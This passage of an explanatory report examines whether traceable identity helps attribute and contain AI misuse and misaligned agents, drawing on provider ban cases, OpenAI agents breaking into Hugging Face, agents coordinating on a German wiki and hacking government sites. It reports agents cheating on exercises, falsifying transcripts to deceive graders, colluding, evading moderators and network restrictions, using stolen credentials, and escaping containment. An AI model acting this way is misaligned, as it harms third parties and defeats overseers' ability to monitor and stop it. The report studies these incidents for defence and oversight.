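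An easier option for states is to have unwitting people register under their own names. The people who worked for the Social Research Center in Latin America apparently had no idea that Russians ran it. If they had registered agents for their research, an accurate owner binding would have led to them rather than to the Russians. The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A registry that checked documents might have stopped the fake journalists, but the center's unwitting employees would have passed.

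If only some providers followed such a rule, users would also move to providers that didn't. The platform for virologists automatically sent biology questions to more permissive models when it expected Claude to refuse them. Its operator would probably also have switched models to avoid a demand for names.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Often the provider has no account belonging to the person it wants to find, as it did in the cases so far. Programs call an AI model with an *API key*, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider will record the activity as the customer's.

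According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. An owner binding on such a key would correctly identify its owner, and so would lead investigators to a victim. The provider can still cancel the key and warn its owner, so the record helps to stop the attack even though it doesn't identify the attacker.

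Resellers also make attribution harder, because they open accounts with the provider and sell access to customers the provider never meets. Anthropic traced an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had drafted the entire application in about an hour. Any name on that account would have been the reseller's. Some customers also reach models through services with *zero data retention*, meaning the provider agrees not to keep the content of conversations. The provider may then have nothing to search, even if the account is genuine.

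Customers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's model was analysing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Anthropic could infer the military connection from the footage, but it could see only the account that Moonshot was using and would have needed Moonshot's records to find the customer's name.

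An identifier could lead back to a reseller's customer only if the reseller had to check its customers and pass their identifiers along. Legitimate resellers could do this while keeping the names in escrow. But the resellers that matter for misuse are those that exist to get around a provider's restrictions, and they have no reason to comply.

### Models with no provider

Some operators have no provider because they run an *open-weight model* (one whose numerical parameters anyone can download) on their own hardware. The largest of these models need expensive machines that most people would have to rent. The rental company would know its customer but might not see what the model was doing.

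Several operators in Anthropic's cases already had a local model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on models that the service hosted itself. Anthropic banned the consultant and admitted that the ban didn't affect the system. A Chinese military researcher was using Claude to program software for planning attacks on air defences, but had already connected the software to a privately hosted model.

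These operators presumably used Claude because it was better than what they could run themselves. Once an open-weight model can do a task well enough, an attacker can run that model instead and leave no account records. Provider records are therefore most useful for tracing misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

Some protection doesn't depend on tracing. Anthropic said that none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and flaws in unpatched devices, and AI made these faster and cheaper to use. A hospital that installs its software updates on time blocks some of these methods without knowing who is attacking it.

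## The Hugging Face intrusion and the speed of containment

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut out an attacker without knowing who it was. The attacker was a group of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym and turned off some of their usual safeguards. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the exercises.

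Hadfield and colleagues open their proposal for agent IDs with this attack, which is a good test of what identity adds in an emergency. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed timelines, and outside researchers read many of the agents' own records. The harm was fairly small, far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. According to a Hugging Face summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking exercises.

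### From break-in to disclosure

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) show how little each company knew about the other's side of the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents obtain the first secrets at 04:38 and start running their own commands at 16:07 | The tests continue |
| 13 July | The security team cuts the agents off, and the last logged action comes at 14:14 | The tests continue |
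| 16 July | The company discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The company tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
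| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Four days later, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the intrusion as a customer that might have lost data. Hugging Face had evidence about the attack and OpenAI had the agents, but neither company knew that the other had the information it needed to connect the two.

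### How the companies made the link

On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents in the tests were breaking into. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had been using the account to store stolen data and other files.

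Among those files, OpenAI found credentials that let programs log in to Hugging Face, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigation had also turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of one of OpenAI's internal services. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, found it ironic that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for help with a clean-up that the victim had already done.

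These clues differ in strength. OpenAI said the matching credentials made a connection possible, but two unrelated hackers can steal the same credential. The shared account has a similar weakness, because the agents had found its login details in a public archive of leaked data, where anyone else could have found them. The hostname pointed specifically to OpenAI, and it would be hard to believe that all three clues were a coincidence.

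The hostname worked roughly like a provider-level identifier, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. It evidently hadn't led Hugging Face to OpenAI by 16 July, perhaps because Hugging Face hadn't found it yet or hadn't recognised it. A label that anyone could look up in a public directory would have been much easier to use.

### Shutting the agents out and switching them off

Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems by closing the flaws the agents had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. None of these steps required knowing who the attacker was. The same measures would have worked against a criminal running an open-weight model on private hardware.

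Noticing the attack was harder. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The break-in also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day.

One delay did involve the defender's identity. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. If the providers had been able to verify that the requests came from Hugging Face's security team, they might have allowed them. Anthropic restricts advanced biological capabilities to trusted users for a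 similar reason.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it couldn't switch them off or keep them from attacking someone else. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it started to do so six days and three hours after the last action in Hugging Face's log.

A call from Hugging Face on 13 July might have saved most of that time. But OpenAI didn't need one, because its own alert led it to start stopping the tests the day before it learned of the connection. Learning of the connection probably affected how far the shutdown went more than when it began. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and on 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed.

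OpenAI had also known weeks earlier that its agents were misbehaving. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity in its research systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

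On both occasions OpenAI knew whose agents they were, but it didn't understand how dangerous they had become, and the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant it was that agents were communicating with each other. This is a serious problem for the argument that identifiers lead to fast containment, because telling a company that its agent is causing trouble helps only if the company takes the warning seriously.

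### Credentials that belonged to other people

The agents did much of their work through other people's accounts. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. They used an Organization 1 customer's leaked login. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

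If each of those accounts had carried an accurate owner binding, the bindings could have led to as many as 16 innocent customers, and none would have led to OpenAI. Anthropic ran into the same problem with stolen API keys. Blaming an innocent customer could have had serious consequences, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before anyone knew who was behind it.

For containment, though, it matters much less whether the credential's owner is innocent. Hugging Face should cancel a credential used in an intrusion whether its owner is the hacker or a victim. This stops whoever is using it, and an innocent owner loses only the time it takes to create a new one.

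Tracing an attack to the wrong person can still turn up useful evidence. The customer whose application the agents had hijacked on Modal wasn't responsible, but the hijacked machine held much of the best evidence. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine and used them to reconstruct what the agents had done.

The danger of blaming the wrong party would have been greater if the attack had seemed to come from abroad. Schneier suggests the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Quickly identifying the company could calm such a crisis if the company could show that the attack was an accident. But a government already suspicious of China might not believe the company.

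### One operator and about 700 agents

The intrusion looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single attacker, and its timeline refers to "the agent" throughout. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents were involved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

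The researchers found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

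An identifier for the agents' operator would have helped Hugging Face most, because one call to OpenAI could have dealt with all 700 agents. A separate number for each instance would have made one incident look like hundreds. An identifier for the model could also have been misleading, because the agents ran on two different models and might have seemed to be two attackers.

OpenAI would have needed more detail to stop only the attackers. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of the agents. OpenAI stopped the whole test, which was reasonable because the other agents were only doing exercises. Stopping 20,000 agents to catch 700 would be much more expensive for a provider whose customers rely on their agents for work.

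Stopping a few ringleaders probably wouldn't have been enough. One agent coordinated many of the others' attempts to cheat, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that even in its active periods it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the message board. Others could have continued without it, because the board preserved the techniques and credentials the agents had shared.

Chan and colleagues' idea of recording which agent created which would also have failed to show which of the 700 attackers had decided to work together. OpenAI had started them separately, and they found each other afterwards. A record of their origins would have shown that they came from the same set of tests, but identifying the ones that cooperated required knowing which agents were communicating with each other.

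The agents chose their own names. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise, and a later agent with the same exercise chose a similar name. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. An agent can also change or copy a self-chosen name, so the operator's systems should assign each instance an identifier that the agent can't change or copy.

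The same goes for the records attached to an identifier. Some agents tried to falsify the transcripts of their actions because they thought an automated grader would check them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to disguise the agents' actions changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. An investigator who had only the agent's own account could identify the right agent and still be misled about what it did.

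### What an identifier could have speeded up

These agents probably wouldn't have shown Hugging Face a useful identifier. They had no reason to volunteer one, and they were acting through other people's machines. OpenAI also had little reason to label the agents' internet traffic, because it didn't intend them to have uncontrolled internet access. Still, if some identifier had survived, such as a hostname listed in a public directory, it could have helped at several points.

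Hugging Face would first have needed to know whom to call. It publishes an email address for reporting security problems, so OpenAI knew how to reach it, but Hugging Face didn't know to call OpenAI. An identifier that led to a provider's emergency contact would have solved this without naming any customer. The contact would have to be available at weekends and have the authority to stop a test. Hugging Face would also have to send evidence, such as times and the names of suspicious accounts, because the conversation on 17 July shows that getting in touch may achieve nothing by itself.

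Responders then need to cancel the credentials the agents are using. Each service can cancel the ones it issued, so responders need to know which credentials the agents hold and who issued them, but they don't need to know who the agents belong to. Hugging Face could cancel its users' stolen credentials, while only Organization 1 or its customer could lock the storage account. If the companies had shared a list of suspicious accounts on 13 July, they could have closed several of the agents' routes at once.

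Cancelling credentials one at a time doesn't work if the agents can make new ones. According to noze, the agents had stolen a key that Hugging Face used to sign credentials, which let them produce valid ones. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents running a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service. To revoke access properly, a company has to replace the stolen key as well as the credentials made with it.

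A provider can also suspend the account paying for the agents. That wasn't an option here, because OpenAI was running its own models and had no customer to suspend. In a more ordinary case, such as Chan and colleagues' malfunctioning recommendation agent, the provider could pause the account as soon as a victim reported the agent's identifier, and investigate afterwards.

Fast suspension would be open to abuse. A company could get a competitor's agents suspended for an afternoon by reporting an attack that never happened. The provider would therefore want evidence it could check against its own records before acting, or at least a way to restore an account quickly. Checking the evidence would take up some of the time that the identifier was supposed to save.

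The last resort is a halt order, which stops every copy of an agent, including those that haven't attacked anyone yet. The operator needs an up-to-date list of everything it is running to carry out the order. OpenAI belatedly discovered another version of its research model on 29 July, which suggests that such a list can be hard to keep, even for the company that built the model.

### Ten minutes, a day and a week

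Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The daily totals reported by noze were 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The first two days of the log cover the agents' preparations elsewhere.

Suppose Hugging Face had noticed the agents at 00:00 on 12 July, about 19 hours after they first obtained secrets from its systems, but couldn't shut them out by itself and had to wait for the operator to stop them. The log contains 5,022 actions after that point. The agents took an average of 2.7 actions a minute on 12 July, so waiting would have allowed the following numbers of further actions.

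| Time until the operator stops the agents | Actions before the halt | Actions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | About 27 | About 4,995 |
| One day | 3,892 | 1,130 |
| One week | 5,022 | None |

The whole attack took less than a week, so taking a week to find the operator would have prevented none of it. In fact, OpenAI first moved to stop the tests more than seven and a half days after the start of 12 July. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents acted about twice as fast, and a ten-minute delay would have allowed about 53 actions.

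The number of actions is only a rough guide to harm. A halt after one day would have prevented less than a quarter of the remaining actions, but it would have come 50 minutes before the agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code. Many of the other actions may have achieved nothing. The attack may also have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to any defence, since many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

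The example overstates the benefit of identifiers because it assumes that Hugging Face noticed the agents on the first night. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, even instant identification would have prevented at most 1,130 actions, or 6% of the log. Detecting the intrusion earlier would have helped Hugging Face much more than learning sooner whose agents they were.

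### From a decision to a halt

OpenAI has since built a system that can stop its models much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also designed it to stop the models if the system itself fails. At their average pace on 12 July, the agents would have taken one or two more actions in 35 seconds.

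The 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to act. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to take the first steps towards stopping the tests, enough time for about 900 actions at the same pace. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents would have about an hour before the halt, enough time for roughly 160 actions.

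That is several times longer than the ten minutes in the example, even though everyone involved works for the same company and nobody has to find out whose agents they are. A victim at another company would first have to notice the attack, read the identifier, reach the right person and convince them. An identifier could shorten some of those steps, but for containment within ten minutes, a provider would have to act on an outsider's report before fully checking it.

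Monitoring by the operator might avoid most of this delay. OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the attack. If the judgement is right, OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they gave Hugging Face anything to trace.

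Halt systems can also fail when someone needs them. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped from a restricted training environment and the kill switch didn't work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This happened even though everyone who needed to know whose model it was already knew.

Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, so it gives Hugging Face no power to stop anything. US lawmakers have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A legal duty to respond to urgent reports could help when a provider is slow or unwilling. It would not help against a criminal running a downloaded model, and the victim would then have to contain the intrusion alone, as Hugging Face did.

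## Misaligned agents traced by outside researchers

After the Hugging Face attack, several groups of researchers began searching the public internet for other agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. The researchers couldn't see any AI company's records, and the agents they found carried no formal identifier. They still traced some of the agents to OpenAI, which later confirmed they were its own.

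OpenAI did not want its agents to misbehave, unlike the criminals and spies whose accounts it bans. These cases therefore help show whether traceable identity is useful against misalignment, where there may be no attacker to deter.

### A message board on an old wiki

Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three co-authors published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

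The agents were answering timed sets of questions about obscure statistics, usually five in a row. They were allowed to read the internet but not to write on it. Some found they could edit old wikis anyway and used DSEWiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

The researchers found the wiki by working out where such agents could leave traces. As Willison recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of software an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to, and its list included early wikis.

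Three clues pointed to OpenAI:

- *Account names.* The agents used about 3,700 names that they had made up themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", as the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).
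- *Network addresses.* About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.
- *Visits from OpenAI.* The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki.

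The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the message board and shut the agents down. Ars Technica called the attribution to OpenAI an educated guess. It was confirmed on 5 September, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

### What each clue was worth

An account name is very weak evidence of who runs an agent, because anyone can use the name "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki. Agents can also be wrong about what they are. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese mapping service. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, which would have led an investigator who believed them to contact Anthropic. The researchers think these agents were probably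 mistaken, and traced the agents' code to an isolated computing environment on Tencent's cloud.

Eicher and colleagues exchanged messages with some of these agents while they were running. One replied that it was in a Tencent environment. This may not be independent confirmation, because the agents had apparently found the researchers' preliminary report by then, and this one may have been repeating what it had read.

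A network address is harder to fake, since a website has to send its reply there. But an Azure address leads only to Microsoft, which rents computers to many customers, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI. It is still a good reason to ask Microsoft, whose records could show which customer was using the address. The wiki agents also sometimes used Amazon's cloud and Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses.

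The visits from OpenAI are the best of the three clues. An outsider would have trouble sending traffic from OpenAI's own addresses, and OpenAI's staff had little other reason to visit a nearly abandoned German wiki ten weeks before anyone wrote about it. The visits alone show only that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and they could have been studying another company's agents. The agents' sudden stop suggests that OpenAI also controlled them, although a test could have ended that day by coincidence.

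The clues are much more persuasive together. To frame OpenAI, someone would have had to rent Azure servers, invent thousands of names, answer questions about statistics for a month, and stop just after OpenAI's staff looked at the site. Timing the stop would have been easy because the visitor log is public, but it is hard to see why anyone would do all this.

| Clue | Could an outsider fake it? | Enough for a phone call? | Enough for a court? |
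|---|---|---|---|
| Names that mention OpenAI | Easily | Yes | No |
| Azure addresses | Easily, by renting from Azure | Yes, to Microsoft | No, but Microsoft's customer records might be |
| OpenAI visits followed by a sudden stop | With difficulty | Yes | Probably not alone |
| OpenAI's acknowledgement | No | The call is no longer needed | Yes, for the facts it admits |
| OpenAI's internal logs | Only with access to OpenAI's systems | Outsiders don't have them | Yes, if the logs are intact |

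These grades are rough, and courts differ in how much proof they require. A phone call needs far less evidence than a lawsuit because a wrong guess does little harm. Even a 20% chance that "OpenAIResearcher" belonged to OpenAI would be enough to justify asking the company, though not suing it.

A lawsuit could produce better evidence. The law firm Steptoe suggests that the notes agents write to one another could have legal consequences, because American litigants have to hand over relevant documents. The wiki's owner could sue on the basis of the public clues and then ask the court for OpenAI's logs, although few people would pay a lawyer over unwanted edits.

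### From the wiki to government websites

Other investigators used the wiki posts to find more sites. They looked for identical strings of data posted elsewhere at about the same time, similar usernames, and activity that seemed to target the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten sites. Matches like these link one site to another, much as a persistent pseudonym would, but they connect the other sites to OpenAI only through the wiki. They also became easier to fake once the wiki data was public.

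Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI oversight, found that AI agents had attempted hacking. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) examines the public records of a service that opens web pages to check them for security threats. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. In May and June they also tried to hack three providers of public data: the statistics site Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these attempts appears to have succeeded. The agents had been given tasks unrelated to hacking, and seem to have tried it because ordinary ways of getting the data had failed.

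Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts to the DSEWiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but didn't directly link the New Mexico attempt. They also found that a kind of traffic they were tracking collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This makes it unlikely that the wiki's own moderators stopped the agents, and so strengthens the case that OpenAI did. The evidence of agents using the service was strong from 6 March 2026 onwards and weaker for November 2025.

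Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) instead connected the two attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which the wiki researchers think were a separate group. OpenAI ran both groups, so the mix-up didn't implicate the wrong company, but it would matter to an engineer trying to work out which agents to stop.

A week later the Transluce researchers published a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. On 17 June, according to Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one failed hacking attempt. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests fit a single question from DeepSearchQA, a public test of research skills. Google wrote that test, so an investigator who guessed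 the operator from the question might have blamed Google.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Canada, where Library and Archives Canada had received 899 requests, 13 of which contained attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents at about the same time, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Their caution looks wise, because the agents on Tencent's cloud later used the same page-checking service as OpenAI's agents had. Agents from different companies may find similar ways around similar obstacles.

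Outside researchers cannot always trace an agent. In two October 2026 reports in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, both the model and its operator are unknown. One report is about searches of historical newspapers, and the other is about analysis of a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The wiki agents were unusually easy to trace because so many of them wrote their developer's name on a site that keeps old edits. More discreet agents would be harder to detect, so the published cases probably make outside tracing look easier than it is.

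### The Medicare breach

On the day of Transluce's first report, the Australian government announced a more serious intrusion. OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Nolan, the agents had accessed non-public information and gained write access to file servers. The breach happened in June, but the government said OpenAI did not tell it until 10 September.

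The agents began with simple tasks involving public data. They later created private accounts and used temporary email addresses, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). The company Asymmetric Security couldn't determine whether they were deliberately covering their tracks. Their intention matters for studying misalignment, but temporary email addresses make agents harder to trace either way.

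Australia didn't have to weigh usernames and network addresses, because OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence than anything outsiders found, since a company is unlikely to confess falsely to hacking a government, though its account could still be incomplete.

OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Such notices reverse the direction of tracing, because the operator starts from its own records and works out whom its agents affected. The recipients don't need to identify anyone or even notice that something was wrong. But this works only if the operator has kept adequate logs and is willing to search them.

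### Where the time went

The agents first posted on DSEWiki on 24 May. Visitors linked to OpenAI appeared 28 days later, and the agents stopped the next day. If those visitors were the first people at OpenAI to find the message board, the company took four weeks to notice the problem and a day to stop it, so it evidently worked out quickly whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't publicly acknowledge the problem until 74 days after the agents stopped.

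Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages on public websites (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). OpenAI's later silence also needs explaining. In its initial statement, the company didn't say when it had learned about the wiki. According to Willison, insiders told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

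The Medicare notification came between 72 and 101 days after the breach, depending on when in June it happened. OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, or discovered it early and said nothing. An identifier alone would not have fixed either problem, because OpenAI didn't have to ask anyone else whose agents were involved.

Disclosure rules might have done more to address the silence. Nolan reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but it is unclear whether the wiki incident counted as one. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed didn't cover this kind of event. OpenAI soon introduced its own reporting framework and disclosed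 six more incidents, as Wheatley reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

An identifier could have helped earlier, on 2 June, when a moderator noticed the agents' posts on DSEWiki and deleted them as spam. If the posts had carried a label with an emergency contact at OpenAI, the moderator could have reported them that day. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week beginning 16 June, roughly three-quarters of the total, so OpenAI would have had two weeks to prevent most of the activity.

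Blocking the agents by name would have achieved much less. Their 18,000 posts appeared under 3,700 names, an average of about five posts per name, so the moderator needed an identifier the agents couldn't change.

### Why identity might help against misalignment

A sceptic could accept all this and still think identifiers are really a tool against misuse. Nobody can threaten a misaligned agent with prison, and it may have no reason to identify itself honestly. Representative Casar's office observed that none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

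Most misaligned agents found so far seem to have had an operator who did not want them to misbehave. Such an operator would probably leave the agent's identity label in place and act on a report of misbehavior, while a criminal would do neither. In this respect, traceable identity could work better against misalignment than against misuse.

The agent's honesty also matters less if the operator's network attaches the label. Willison infers that all of the wiki agents' web traffic passed through an OpenAI *proxy*, a computer that relays requests. A proxy could add a signature to each request, like the one that already accompanies requests from ChatGPT agent. The agent wouldn't have to cooperate or know about the signature.

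Such a label might have survived some of the agents' attempts to escape their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network rules, and 14 minutes later another reported using it successfully. By Willison's account, the trick disguised a request's destination, but the request still passed through the proxy. The proxy could therefore have signed the request even though it failed to block it.

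A public label would also identify the company behind an agent even if the company stayed silent. If OpenAI's name had been on the posts, the wiki's moderator wouldn't have needed OpenAI to come forward. But labels would expose companies' mistakes, which gives them a reason not to label experimental agents. A company may want a misbehaving agent stopped but be much less keen for the public to find out about it, so some companies might add labels only if the law or important websites required it.

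### How a capable agent could get around it

Labels get lost when an agent works through someone else's service. When the page-checking service opened a website for an agent, the website received a request from the service. OpenAI's signature would have reached only the service, unless the service passed it on. Services that fetch pages for other people could keep the signatures they receive and release them after a complaint, but every such service would have to do so.

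Agents can also use other people's credentials. Nolan reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents had searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to get crime statistics from a site run by the FBI. The data was public, so the harm was small, but tracing the keys would have led to their owners, as with the stolen keys in Anthropic's cases. On DSEWiki, agents also impersonated the site's moderators.

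A network label would help detect borrowed keys. If a request signed by OpenAI carried a key registered to a private individual, the mismatch would be a warning. This check fails once an agent controls a computer outside its operator's network, because the agent can then send requests that its operator never sees or signs. The Hugging Face attackers gained this kind of control when they took over a customer's application on Modal.

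The wiki agents showed some ability to adapt when people got in their way. One noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. If websites used labels to block agents, agents might look for routes that removed the label. Training could make this worse by rewarding agents that finished their tasks after losing their labels. Agents would have less reason to avoid a label that website operators used only to find out whom to contact, although an agent that expected a complaint to end its task might still try.

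### Punishment, and tracing after the harm

Punishment can make a company more careful even though it doesn't deter the agent, but small incidents put little of this pressure on the company. The DSEWiki incident probably took up some of a moderator's time, and court-awarded compensation for that would hardly affect OpenAI's budget. Embarrassment and questions from senators probably had more effect, and both depend on outsiders finding out who was responsible.

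Tracing also happens after at least some of the harm. This weakens the case for identifiers less when an incident lasts for weeks, because a trace made after the first hundred posts comes before most of the others. Minor incidents at different sites can also reveal a wider problem if someone connects them. The wiki, the Department of Education and the Australian health institute each saw only part of what OpenAI's agents were doing, and with a common label they would have seen that they shared a problem.

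Even then, somebody has to act on the warning. The wiki agents largely stopped on 22 June, and another group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks later. If OpenAI's staff had found the wiki by then, they already had an example of agents using the internet to cooperate in ways nobody intended, but that didn't stop it from happening again. If an agent could do catastrophic damage in an hour, even a prompt warning might come too late.

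### Careless, unaware and absent operators

How much traceable identity helps against a misaligned agent depends largely on what the agent's operator knows. An *unaware operator* doesn't realise what its agent is doing, as was probably true of OpenAI during the first weeks of the wiki activity. A phone call helps most in this case, because the caller can tell the operator what its agent is doing and needs to know only which company to ring.

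A *careless operator* knows about the risk and does too little about it. Telling it that its agent is misbehaving may achieve nothing, as when OpenAI's staff looked into a security alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Traceable identity then helps only if someone can penalize the operator, which usually requires better evidence than phoning it with a warning does. An operator can also be careless in one way and unaware in another. OpenAI seems to have assumed that agents limited to reading web pages couldn't change them. Willison calls this assumption naive, and it may have helped keep OpenAI from noticing what the agents wrote.

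If an agent has no operator, there is nobody to call or sue. A label could still help services recognise the agent and refuse to deal with it, but an agent that had escaped its operator's control would probably have left the network that attached the label.

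## An experiment in tracing agents through provider logs

Chocron and colleagues tested a way to trace AI agents without labelling them in advance. When there is a reason to trace an agent, an investigator plants a distinctive signal in something the agent is about to read. The company hosting the agent's model then searches its logs for that signal, and the matching entry leads to a customer's account.

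### How a trace works

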